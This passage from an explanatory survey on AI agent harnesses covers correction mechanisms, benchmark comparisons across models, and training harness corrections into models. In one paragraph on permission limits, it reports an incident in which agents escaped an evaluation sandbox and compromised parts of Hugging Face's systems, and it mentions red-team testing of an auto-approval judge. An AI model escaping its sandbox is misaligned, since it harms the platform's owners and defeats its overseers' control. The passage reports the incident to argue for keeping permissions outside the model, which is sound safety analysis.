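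Limits like the one on tool calls can cause failures. In *The harness that decides least wins*, Alfred and Bob (2026) gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 a task that included a 35-second build. In a harness that stopped every command after 20 seconds, the models succeeded in one of four attempts. When they could choose the time limit, they succeeded in all four. The task was designed to expose the limit, so the result is weak evidence of how often such failures happen in ordinary work.

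### Why permission limits need a different test

Better task performance alone is no reason to remove a permission limit. The limit restricts the harm an agent can do by mistake or because an attacker has misled it, and a more capable agent can do more damage. Vaykhansky and Shaket (2026) argue in Red Hat's *Agent harness engineering* that abilities can move into the model but permissions and sandboxing must remain outside it. They cite a July 2026 incident in which highly capable agents escaped an evaluation sandbox and compromised parts of the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face's systems.

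Evidence for relaxing a limit should come from attempts to make the agent misbehave. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model judges actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. Wu told Willison that Anthropic had tested this mode with thousands of evaluations and had outside testers try to trick it. Even with that testing, Anthropic was only replacing one control with another. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one type of action at a time, using evidence about that type only. A good record of editing files, for example, would not justify letting an agent publish software without approval.

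## Whether better models need less correction

Developers who say better models need less of a harness may mean that a particular correction loses its value, that a whole harness adds less to a model's results, or that harnesses are getting smaller. Any of these can be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would test it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A given correction loses value | Turning the same part off for successive models on the same tasks | The newer models may pass nearly every task, which leaves the part nothing to correct |
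| A whole harness adds less | Running successive models in a full harness and a minimal one, on easy and hard tasks | A full harness also has better tools, so the gain does not come from correction alone |
| Harnesses are getting smaller | Measuring the code and prompts in successive releases | Developers may move text elsewhere instead of deleting it |

The length of a system prompt is the weakest evidence of how much correction a model needs. When Anthropic cut most of Claude Code's system prompt, for example, it moved some of that text into skills and tool descriptions.

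### Smaller gains on familiar tasks

Ramp, a business finance company, ran coding models in their native harnesses and in a generic harness that offered only a command line. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) compares the results for 13 models with their scores on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The table shows the three models that lost the most performance in the generic harness and the three that lost the least.

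| Model | Ability index | Native harness | Generic harness | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |

Stronger models tended to lose less. A straight line fitted to all 13 models explains 30% of the variation in the losses (R² = 0.304, p = 0.051). If ability and loss were unrelated, a trend at least this strong would appear about 5% of the time.

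Ability clearly does not fully explain the losses. Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra have almost the same index score, but one lost 0.8 points and the other 9.8. The native harnesses also differ, so a small loss may mean either that the model needs little help or that its native harness gives little.

The tasks probably come from Ramp's own code, since InstaLILY, a company that builds similar tests, reports that Ramp made an earlier benchmark that way. micjm's post does not give the number of attempts, but every score in the table is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests 500 attempts per model in each harness. If those attempts were independent, each change would have a standard error of about 3 points, so the losses of nine or ten points are probably real, but the three smallest changes could all be due to chance.

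Gains have also shrunk between generations of the same model family. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected SWE-bench Verified leaderboard scores for Claude models that had run both in mini-SWE-agent and in a fuller harness. The last column below, calculated from the paper's figures, gives the gain as a share of the tasks that the model failed in mini-SWE-agent.

| Fuller harness | Model | Score in mini-SWE-agent | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
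|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 13.6 | 29% |
| OpenHands | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 5.5 | 16% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 9.6 | 20% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 4.1 | 12% |
| Listed only as "Tools" | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 10.4 | 22% |
| Listed only as "Tools" | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 7.5 | 21% |

A stronger model fails fewer tasks, so a harness that always fixed a fifth of the failures would add fewer points with each generation. This effect accounts for nearly all of the decline in the "Tools" entries. With the newer model, OpenHands and SWE-agent also fixed a smaller share of the failures, which is better evidence that the model needed them less.

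Hu's team then ran its own comparison on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs. It tested five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models, each in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, a full commercial-style harness. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from 6 percentage points (18 tasks) with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 (8 tasks) with Qwen3.7-Max. But among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode barely helped the oldest, DeepSeek-R1, helped DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 more, and made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 34.3% with it and 33.7% without.

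The choice between two full harnesses may matter less too. In one widely shared test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77% in Claude Code and 93% in Cursor. danjcleary reran the benchmark with newer models and reports in *Harness as a Service* that the gap was only 0.2 points for both Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Both models still ran in a harness, so the result does not show that they could do without one. The gap may also have narrowed because the two products became equally good at the ordinary programming tasks in the benchmark.

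Outside programming, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had strong models build harnesses to help weaker ones answer questions about what characters in a story believe or want. In each of 72 runs, the builder worked from 195 examples with answers, and the researchers then tested its harness on a full set of 3,900 questions. The best harness raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was already stronger, gained less.

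Part of that difference is unavoidable, because a model that starts above 0.577 has no room to gain 0.423. The study also had only these two target models. Besides correcting mistakes, the best harnesses moved much of the reasoning into ordinary code. In one of the four question sets, the answers followed rules regular enough for code to exploit fully.

### Larger gains on harder tasks

Most of the evidence for shrinking gains comes from tasks that models already do fairly well or that developers have worked on for years. Hu's team found a different pattern on ProgramBench, where the agent has to rebuild an entire program from scratch but can run the original to see how it behaves. On a sample of 70 tasks, OpenCode did not help the weaker models more, and only the newest models benefited consistently. The same pattern appeared on GitTaskBench, a set of 54 open-ended tasks involving existing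 code.

The contrast is clearest for the strongest model in each family. The ProgramBench figures here come from all 200 of its tasks.

| Model | OpenCode's lead on SWE-bench Pro | OpenCode's lead on ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.7 points | 8.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.6 points | 7.3 points |

Hu and colleagues suggest that recent models may have been trained specifically for repair tasks like those in SWE-bench, which would make them less dependent on a harness for such tasks. If so, a small gain from a harness on these tasks reflects that training as well as the models' general ability, and does not predict the gain on unfamiliar work.

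Some of the help on ProgramBench was corrective. With the minimal harness, Qwen3.7-Max tended to explore the original program either too little or too much. In one task, it ran a calendar program only three times before writing its own version, which passed 62% of the tests. With the researchers' fuller harness, it ran the original 45 times and its version passed 75%. In another task, it made 43 trial runs with the fuller harness instead of 133, and the share of tests passed rose from 25% to 68%. The researchers picked these two cases as illustrations, but the cases show that a strong model can still stop too early or keep working without making progress when the job is large enough.

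The team also added parts to the minimal harness one at a time. Specialized helper agents, which studied the original program, compared outputs and reviewed the result, raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 5.9 points. File tools raised it by 4.6, a to-do list with reminders raised it only slightly, and compressing old conversation lowered it by 4.9. DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed the same pattern. Tools and targeted checks helped both models more than reminders did.

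Before collecting data, Starace (2026) predicted in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that stronger models would depend less on the choice of harness. The study tested five models on research questions in three harnesses: a simple loop, one that planned before acting, and one with separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst harness was, as predicted, narrower for the three flagship models (4 to 13 points) than for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (23 points).

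On the harder questions, the prediction failed. After Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault, Claude Opus 4.7 had a gap of 28 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a gap of 22. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gaps fall to 14 and 10 points, and Haiku's gap of 20 is the largest in the Claude family. GPT-5.5 had a gap of 6 points, so the model's developer seemed to matter more than its ability. The simple loop also had different web tools from the other two harnesses, and Starace ran every model with reasoning turned off. The study is good evidence that the gap does not always shrink as models improve, but it does not show how much of Opus's gap came from correction.

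### One correction across several models

The most direct test of a correction is to turn it off for several models. Wang and Huang (2026) did this in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* with four models small enough to fit on an ordinary graphics card. Their harness, Mingbird, runs six checks on the agent's files before it accepts that a task is finished. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on 18 tasks.

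| Model size (billions of parameters) | Loss when the completion checks are off |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.080 |
| 1.9 | 0.117 |
| 3.7 | 0.003 |
| 4.7 | −0.004 (a slight gain) |

With only 18 tasks, none of the four differences is distinguishable from zero, so the results only weakly suggest that better models stop needing this correction. The largest model also scored 0.98 with the checks on, which left almost no errors to correct. The checks might have helped it on harder tasks.

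Mingbird's rule for blocking an action that the model keeps repeating had a much larger effect. Removing that rule alone cut the smallest model's score by 0.411 and left eight of the 18 tasks with no output. In another harness, the same model asked for a folder listing 274 times, nearly always with the same command, and each error message lengthened the context until it was full. On the same task, Mingbird disabled the command and cleared most of the context, and the model then wrote the file. Wang and Huang tested this rule only on the smallest model, so their results don't show how its effect changes with model size. But people still run such small models to save money or keep data on their own machines, and a loop blocker matters for these models in late 2026 much as it did for larger models earlier.

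In the same study, whether the differences between harnesses shrink with larger models depends on which harnesses are compared. Mingbird's lead over its best rival fell from 0.461 with the smallest model to 0.071 with the largest. The gap between the best and worst of the five harnesses did not shrink, partly because one harness required a reply format that none of the small models handled well. Wang and Huang, who built Mingbird, conclude that results from their four models cannot settle whether harnesses matter less as models grow. Mingbird's shrinking lead is still informative because the rival that closed most of the gap was pi, a minimal harness with four tools and no completion checks, whose score rose from 0.172 to 0.893 as the models grew.

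More detailed instructions are another common correction. *It's Not the Capability* (Cho, 2026) tested six models on 24 small file-handling tasks with three prompts. The short prompt contained little beyond the task, the medium one added a four-step procedure and a list of permitted files, and the detailed one had six stages and explicit criteria for success.

| Model | Short | Medium | Detailed |
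|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 58% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, with reasoning | 88% | 75% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 96% | 88% |
| Gemma 4, 2B | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 0% | 58% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 17% | 4% | 21% |

Of the three smallest models, Gemma did equally well with every prompt, Llama did badly with all of them, and the small Qwen model succeeded only with the medium one. Size is therefore a poor guide to how much instruction a model needs. Each model attempted each task once, so differences of two or three tasks mean little. Gemini's fall from 23 passes to 14 is less likely to be due to chance. All of its failures with the longer prompts were format errors, and Cho suggests that the procedures led it to describe its work when the task required only data.

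Corrections can also depend on the model's own judgment. *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a reviewer that reads each step the agent proposes and can replace it before it is carried out. The same model served as both agent and reviewer. Each of the 100 tasks gave the agent a chemical product and asked which molecules it was made from. For comparison, the researchers also ran each model in a plain harness and in one with specialized code, including chemistry tools, instructions and automatic checks.

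| Model, strongest first | Plain harness | Specialized code | Reviewer without guidance | Reviewer with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 66% | 53% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31% | 56% | 30% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 58% | 32% | 57% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16% | 48% | 12% | 36% |

Without guidance, the reviewer helped the strongest model slightly and hurt the weakest slightly, though on 100 tasks both changes could be chance. With guidance adapted from the specialized code, it helped every model. The guided reviewer did slightly better than the code itself for the two strongest models but 12 points worse for the weakest. A weak model may need review the most but be the least able to provide it. The weakest model's reviewer replaced 66% of the steps it read, and Ye and colleagues judge that its edits did more harm than good.

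The specialized code added 32 points for the weakest model and 16 for the strongest. The gains are much closer as a share of the tasks each model failed in the plain harness, at 38% and 32%. The strongest model gained fewer points mostly because it had fewer failures to fix.

### Aids that stronger models use better

How much some parts of a harness help depends on how well the model uses them. In compaction, for example, the harness decides when to shorten the conversation, but the model writes the summary. Anthropic tested this on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% regardless of its compaction budget. With the same setup, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Claude Opus 4.6 84%.

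Anthropic presents these results as a sign that Claude has become better at choosing what to remember. The scores also depend on how well a model searches, and the Opus models may be better at that too. Anthropic gives no scores without compaction, which would help separate the two. Sonnet's flat result is more informative than the gap between the models, because it shows that Sonnet could not take advantage of a larger budget.

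The files that Claude models kept while playing Pokémon show the difference. Claude Sonnet 3.5 used its memory folder to record what the game's characters said. By step 14,000 it had 31 files, including two nearly identical ones about caterpillar Pokémon, and had only reached the game's second town. At the same point, Claude Opus 4.6 had three gym badges, which mark progress through the game, and ten files sorted into folders. One file listed lessons from its failures, such as which opponents to defeat quickly and which walls it had confirmed were solid.

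The folder did help a weaker model on a related search benchmark, raising Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 60.4% to 67.2%. But better notes made the same folder more valuable to a later model.

Compaction and memory folders mostly extend what a model can do rather than correct its weaknesses. These results therefore show that a harness can keep helping a lot as models improve, but not that models still need the same corrections.

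### Why the results point in different directions

On a fixed set of tasks, a better model makes fewer mistakes for the harness to correct. This explains much of the decline in the leaderboard scores and in the chemistry tasks without assuming any change in how well the harness works.

Better models can also use corrections better. The earlier formula for the value of a check multiplies the share of tasks that start out wrong by the share of errors caught and the share of those repaired. With the figures from Luo's study of terminal agents, it gives gains of about 15 points for Qwen3.5-9B, 24 for Qwen3.6-27B, 21 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 19 for GPT-5.5. The weakest model made the most errors but repaired few of them, while the strongest had fewer to repair. The gain was largest for a model in between, much as OpenCode helped the middle generations of DeepSeek most. These figures don't account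 for any damage to correct work.

That damage matters more as models improve, because a larger share of their answers is right to begin with. Examples of the damage include Gemini's trouble with longer prompts and the to-do reminders that kept newer Claude models to an outdated plan. Few studies measure this harm separately, so its usual size is unknown. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.4 points higher in Ramp's generic harness than in its native one, but a difference of that size could be due to chance.

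People also give better models harder work. A model that fails 5% of repair tasks may fail half the time when it has to rebuild a whole program, so the share of its work that needs correcting rises again. If the model is also better at acting on feedback, a check could raise its score more than it did for a weaker model on easier tasks. The ProgramBench results fit this explanation, but they are equally consistent with the idea that strong models make better use of tools. In OpenCode, the oldest Qwen model made 40 tool calls per repair task and the newest made 72, in about the same number of steps.

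### Whether harnesses dissolve or their useful parts move

The case that harnesses will disappear rests on more than the deletion of old reminders, because a strong model with a command line can build much of the remaining harness for itself. Anthropic points out that Claude's skills and memory tools all combine a command line and a text editor. When Anthropic let Claude Opus 4.6 write code to filter its own tool results, its BrowseComp accuracy rose from 45.3% to 61.6%, and no engineer had to decide in advance what to filter out. If this continues, a harness could shrink to a command line, a place to store files, and the permissions that restrict them. The scores of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 in Ramp's generic harness fit this view.

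The parts of a harness that are useful may change as models improve, partly because people give better models harder work. Few teams would keep a stronger model on tasks its predecessor had mastered, so a comparison on those tasks misses where the new model fails. Anthropic's evaluator became unnecessary for simple applications but still found faults in ambitious ones. Also, however capable a model is, it can't know whether a program runs until something runs it. The model could run that test itself, and recent models nearly always check their work. But in Luo's study, only about half of the solutions that passed the agents' own checks were correct, so a better check could still have helped.

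Saving money is another reason to keep a harness. *Elicitation or Expansion?* reports that a tuned harness let an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model beat a 32-billion-parameter one in the original harness on questions that combine several facts, although tuning also left agents less able to solve harder problems. If the smaller model can do the job, a company may prefer maintaining the corrections to paying for a larger model. The choice of harness can also affect cost far more than success rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by no more than 8 points between harnesses, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

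Both sides can accept that particular corrections become unnecessary as models improve, and that a full harness adds less on tasks a model has mastered. They disagree about tasks at the edge of a model's ability. A fair test would run several generations of models in a minimal and a full harness, on tasks that each model passes about half the time in the minimal one. If the full harness still improved results less for newer models, that would be strong evidence that better models need less of a harness. The test should also turn off the corrective parts separately, because a steady gain across generations might come entirely from better tools.

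None of these studies did all of this. The ProgramBench comparison comes closest, and its results favor the view that different parts of the harness become useful as models improve. But it used open-weight models with reasoning turned off, and limited them to 300 steps per task instead of the benchmark's usual 1,000. Ramp tested much stronger models, but on only one set of tasks, so its results don't show whether Fable 5.2 would still do as well with only a command line on harder tasks.

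## Training the corrections into the model

A harness's corrections take up space in the context window or require extra model calls on every run. A developer who can train the model can instead teach it the corrected behavior, so that the harness no longer has to supply it. This is a form of distillation, training one model (the student) to reproduce the behavior of another model or system (the teacher). Here the teacher is usually a model working with the harness's help, and the student has to do the same work without that help.

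The developer first collects runs in which a correction led to better work, then trains the student model on the improved behavior with the correction left out of its context. The developer then tests the student with the correction turned off. If the student does well only when a reminder is present, it has learned to follow the reminder but still needs it.

*Training with Harnesses* (2026) did this with fixed procedures, such as planning a math solution before writing it. Later studies applied distillation to agents that use tools over many steps.

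### Learning from reminders

In *OPRD* (on-policy reminder distillation), Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, to repair software without reminders. "On-policy" means that the model being trained learns from its own attempts.

The researchers first trained each model on 8,000 successful coding runs, then on 2,000 examples of following reminders. The second stage raised the 4B model's rate of following reminders from 49% to 77%. Following reminders matters because a copy of the same model serves as the teacher, and the model can learn little from a teacher that ignores them.

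The student then attempts real programming tasks with no reminders, and automated tests grade the result. When an attempt fails, the system looks back through its trace and writes two kinds of reminder:

- A global reminder applies to the whole attempt. The system reads the test results, merges failures with the same cause and keeps at most five. In one example, the reminder reported that three tests had passed and two had failed, named the two, and asked the agent to reread the task.
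- A turn-local reminder applies only to the next decision after a particular tool result. For example, if an edit fails because the old text appears in several places, the reminder asks for a longer piece of text.

Keeping a local reminder in place for the rest of the run could give the agent irrelevant or conflicting advice as the work changes.

The system discards many candidate reminders. It keeps a turn-local reminder only if its trigger was visible to the agent at the time and the desired next action is specific enough to verify. The reminder's text must not reveal the correct solution or add a requirement to the task. Ten of the 32 types of turn-local reminder follow fixed rules. For the other 22, a model judges whether the situation fits, and the system requires a confidence of at least 0.90.

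The teacher does not attempt the task again. It receives the student's failed attempt with the reminders inserted, and calculates how likely each possible next token would be at every point. Training pushes the student toward those probabilities, although the student's context has no reminders. Successful attempts need no teacher, and the student simply learns to repeat them. The training objective is to minimize the sum of two averages:

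- for tokens in successful attempts: −log p_S(y)
- for tokens in failed attempts: Σ p_S(v) · log( p_S(v) / p_T(v) )

Here y is the token the student generated, p_S is the student's probability without reminders, and p_T is the teacher's probability with them. The sum covers the 100 tokens v that are most likely under either model. The second expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Dongre and colleagues used to measure drift. It is large when the student assigns a high probability to a token that is unlikely under the teacher, so training concentrates on the mistakes the student is most likely to make.

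The table shows the average share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, all without reminders.

| Training completed | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.6% | 44.4% |
| Successful coding runs | 39.3% | 47.9% |
| Examples of following reminders | 41.6% | 50.5% |
| OPRD | 47.9% | 55.9% |

Over the whole of training, the 4B model's score rose from 50.4% to 61.2% on Verified, from 24.2% to 30.5% on Pro and from 35.3% to 52.0% on Multilingual. OPRD accounts for 6.3 points of the average gain, and the earlier training for the other 5. Just before OPRD, giving the model reminders while it worked had raised its average by 4.9 points, so OPRD improved the score at least as much as the reminders did.

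However, some of the 6.3 points may have come from training on the successful attempts. Luo, Lai and colleagues do not report a version trained only on those attempts, so it is unclear how much the reminders contributed.

The model also made fewer mistakes along the way. On 200 separate tasks, recorded errors fell from 446 with the original 4B model to 222 after OPRD. This count is a narrower measure than the benchmark scores because it covers the kinds of error that the reminders target, and GPT-5.4 identified many of them.

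### Training on a reviewer's corrections

Ye and colleagues also used the step-by-step reviewer from Harness-Zero to produce training data, with Qwen3.5-9B as the student and GPT-5.6 Sol as the reviewer.

They first had another model, Kimi K3, build specialized harnesses for spreadsheets, AppWorld and the chemistry task described earlier, one for each. Runs from these harnesses would make poor training data because they contain calls to tools that the student will not have later. So the researchers turned each harness into private guidance for the reviewer, while the student worked in a minimal harness with only a command line.

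For example, the spreadsheet harness had code that compared the file before and after the work, and blocked the agent from finishing if it had overwritten cells filled in as examples. The reviewer cannot open the file, so if the student tries to finish without making this comparison, the reviewer replaces the student's closing message with a command that makes it, and the student receives the output. The training record contains the command and its output, but not the rejected message or the reviewer's reasons, so every correction appears as something the student could have done itself.

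The researchers trained the student on 487 spreadsheet runs, 282 AppWorld runs and 500 chemistry runs, then tested it without the reviewer or the specialized harness.

| Model and harness | Spreadsheets | AppWorld | Chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, minimal harness | 31.0% | 26.8% | 12.0% | 23.3% |
| Original model, specialized harness | 39.0% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 41.7% |
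| Separate student for each area, minimal harness | 44.0% | 58.9% | 30.0% | 44.3% |
| One student for all areas, minimal harness | 47.0% | 39.3% | 21.0% | 35.8% |

The separate students clearly improved on the original model. Their 2.6-point average lead over the specialized harnesses could be due to chance, because the tests had only 100 spreadsheet tasks, 56 AppWorld scenarios and 100 chemistry tasks. But they used 27 to 86% fewer tokens than the original model did in those harnesses, which is a good reason to prefer them even if the scores are equal.

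Chemistry improved the least relative to its specialized harness. The chemistry harness supplied code to generate candidate answers and knowledge about reactions, while the other two mostly enforced procedures, such as inspecting a file before editing it. Procedures seem easier to learn from a few hundred examples.

Ye's team also trained students on other kinds of chemistry runs. The quality of the runs was a poor predictor of how much the students learned.

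| Source of the training runs | Success of those runs | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal harness | 52.0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, specialized harness | 62.0% | 3% |
| Original student, specialized harness | 39.4% | 12% |
| Reviewer without guidance | 44.2% | 11% |
| Reviewer with the correct answer | 98.6% | 15% |
| Reviewer with guidance | 59.4% | 30% |

Most of these runs did not improve on the untrained model, which scored 12%. The student that scored 3% kept trying to call tools that existed only in the specialized harness. A reviewer that had the answer could lead the student to it through shortcuts that did not work on new problems.

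A strong model's runs also contain few of the mistakes a weaker student will make, so they include few examples of recovering from them. After training on GPT-5.6 Sol's own runs, the student repeated an identical command at least five times in 13% of spreadsheet tests and 21% of AppWorld tests. After training on reviewed runs, those rates were 0% and 1%.

To see which habits the students had learned, Ye and colleagues identified 28 behaviors that the original model had shown on certain tasks only with the specialized harness. Without that harness, the students showed these behaviors on the same tasks 82% of the time on average. They always reloaded a saved spreadsheet to check it, but retrieved every page of a list in AppWorld only 40% of the time. The average probably overstates the effect of training a little, because the original model might have shown some of these behaviors if it had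 tried again without the harness.

### How much the corrections add to ordinary training

Ye's team tested whether a student improves just as much by practicing without corrections. They let the student make twice as many attempts on its own and trained it on the successful ones. Its AppWorld score rose from 26.8% to 50.0%, nearly three quarters of the gain from training on reviewed runs. Its spreadsheet score did not change, and its chemistry score rose by only 2 points. Practice helps less when the model rarely succeeds or learns only from tasks it can already do.

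In *Harness-S*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison using reinforcement learning, which makes a model's actions more likely when they lead to success. They trained their model in a basic harness. If every attempt at a task failed, the model tried again in several specialized versions of that harness, each built to fix different failures, and learned from the attempts that succeeded. The researchers then tested Qwen3.5-4B on AppWorld in the basic harness.

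| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 31.9% |
| Reinforcement learning in the basic harness | 49.0% |
| The same, with extra attempts in the basic harness after failures | 51.9% |
| Harness-S, with extra attempts in specialized harnesses | 56.9% |

About 5 of the 25 points gained therefore came from the specialized harnesses rather than from practice or extra attempts. The trained model also benefited less from those harnesses. Choosing the most suitable harness for each task raised average success by 13.5 points before training and by 4.6 points afterwards.

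Ordinary reinforcement learning made some habits worse even as scores rose. The share of AppWorld runs in which the model repeated the same code rose from 15% to 30%, but fell to 10% with Harness-S. The share of runs in which the model read back what it had changed fell from 69% to 57%, but stayed at 69% with Harness-S. Rewarding only the final result can therefore create new weaknesses for a harness to correct.

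### What a model may be unable to learn

Besides correcting a model's habits, some harnesses call the model many times, keep track of its answers and use them to determine the next call. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) argue in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* that a model may be able to do every step of such a procedure but be unable to carry out the whole procedure alone.

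Their example is checking whether a route exists between two places on a map of one-way roads. The model only has to answer whether a road leads directly from one place to another, which it can look up. The harness keeps a list of the places it has reached, asks the model about roads out of each one, and continues until it reaches the destination or has no places left to check. For a map of N places, this takes at most N² questions.

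A student without the harness has to answer from the whole map at once. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces a token, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence. Finding the route may take more steps than that, and the route can get longer as the map grows. Models of this kind can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that covers circuits of fixed depth. Route-finding is among the hardest problems in another class, NL. Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that TC⁰ does not contain all of NL. If they are right, no such model can solve every map.

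A little written reasoning does not remove this limit. If the input has n symbols and the reasoning is at most a fixed multiple of log n tokens long, the number of possible reasoning texts grows only as a power of n. A fixed-depth circuit of polynomial size could check all of them in parallel, so the student is still limited to TC⁰. The proof does not cover longer reasoning, which can let a model solve harder problems. It also rules out only a perfect score on maps of every size, so a student might still do well on the maps people actually use.

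Gai and colleagues tested the idea with very small models, of about 680,000 parameters, on tasks such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box through a maze. Their harness used the model to suggest moves and a standard search method to explore them. It solved 99% of puzzles like those in training. A student model of the same size, trained on records of these searches, solved far fewer, and twenty times as many records or longer training hardly helped. Larger students came closer, but even the largest was 13 points behind. When the harness used a different search method, the largest students did better than it did.

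The effect of longer reasoning was clearest in arithmetic problems that took 20 steps. The researchers trained models to write out a chosen number of the steps before answering. Models that wrote out only a few steps did far worse alone than with a harness that checked each step and backtracked after errors. Accuracy rose sharply between 18 and 19 written steps, and models working alone matched the harness only when they wrote out 19 or 20.

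The same problem appeared with an ordinary language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on competition mathematics. The harness used 85 model calls to collect 64 independent solutions and combine them in stages, and it reached 43.6%. A student of the same size, trained to produce the whole process in one response, leveled off at about 36%, compared with about 31% for the original model. A 4B student scored higher than the harness. One response takes much less computation than 85 calls, which makes the comparison uneven but is also the practical reason to want such a student.

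Harness-Zero's students may have avoided this limit because they could still take many turns and run programs from a command line. They mostly learned when to inspect or check something. These results suggest that habits such as rereading a file are good candidates for training, but a broad search over many possible solutions may still need a harness, a larger model or much longer reasoning.

### Dependence on the harness used in training

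A model trained inside one harness may learn habits that suit only that harness. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) compared original and further-trained models on SWE-bench Verified in four harnesses. The two further-trained models below learned from runs in OpenHands, the source of most public training data for coding agents.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
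|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, original | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego, trained from it | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench, trained from it | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

The training usually helped, whichever harness was used, but by very different amounts. The Nebius model gained 24.5 points in OpenHands and only 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego did worse than the original model in OpenCode because it wrote tool requests in a format that OpenCode could not read.

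Training explains only part of the differences between harnesses. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the differences to training because the original models' scores varied by fewer points, but Qwen3-32B's scores already ranged from 8% to 29% before further training. Some of the OpenHands scores come from earlier reports rather than the researchers' own runs.

Habits such as planning can partly carry over to other harnesses. The same team trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful runs in Claude Code that began with a plan. When tested without a separate planning step, the model scored 10 points higher in Claude Code, but only 3.8 points higher in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. OPRD's tests all ran in Claude Code, so its gains might also be smaller in other harnesses.

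One possible remedy is to train the model in several harnesses. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model, describes training with many small harnesses built from interchangeable parts, so that the model's methods do not depend on any one harness. The report also warns against training in full commercial harnesses. Their many instructions often have no effect on whether the task succeeds, so a model rewarded only for success may learn to ignore them.

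Training on a variety of harnesses has not, by itself, reliably solved the problem. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on runs from four harnesses, using two ways of comparing rewards. Average scores rose by 0.48 and 0.77 points in those harnesses and changed by −0.03 and +0.13 points in a fifth, unfamiliar one. None of these changes was clearly distinguishable from zero, while scores in the best and worst training harnesses differed by 7.13 points. The model solved fewer than 10% of tasks on average even in the best harness, and it learned mostly from a fixed set of old runs, so a stronger model or more practice might give a different result.

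Other results are more encouraging. In *HarnessBandit* (2026), a system chose which of six harnesses a small model should practice in next. In an unfamiliar harness, the trained model solved more tasks at least once in three attempts than the original model did, but its score on the strictest measure, which rewards consistency, stayed at 26.7%. The model trained with Harness-S also outscored its ordinarily trained counterpart in Claude Code and another outside harness, but scored lower in both than in its own harness.

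A team that trains a correction into its model should therefore test the model in each harness it plans to use before removing the correction from that harness. It should also keep the earlier version of the model. A developer can delete an outdated reminder in minutes but may have to train the model further to remove a behavior it no longer needs.

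## Comparing scores when the harness does part of the work

A model trained in one harness may do much worse in another, so an agent's score reflects both the model and the harness. Leaderboards often name only the model. If two entries use different models in different harnesses, the model or the harness could explain the gap between their scores. *Inside the Scaffold* points out that either could also explain a difference in behavior, so reading the traces doesn't show which one is responsible.

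### Three ways to compare models

| Design | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One generic harness for every model | How do the models compare when they have the same basic tools? | The harness may suit some models better than others |
| Each model in its native harness | Which developer's product does better? | The result does not separate the model from its harness |
| The best harness found for each model within a budget | How much can each model do when someone works to get the most out of it? | The result depends on how much time and skill went into each model |

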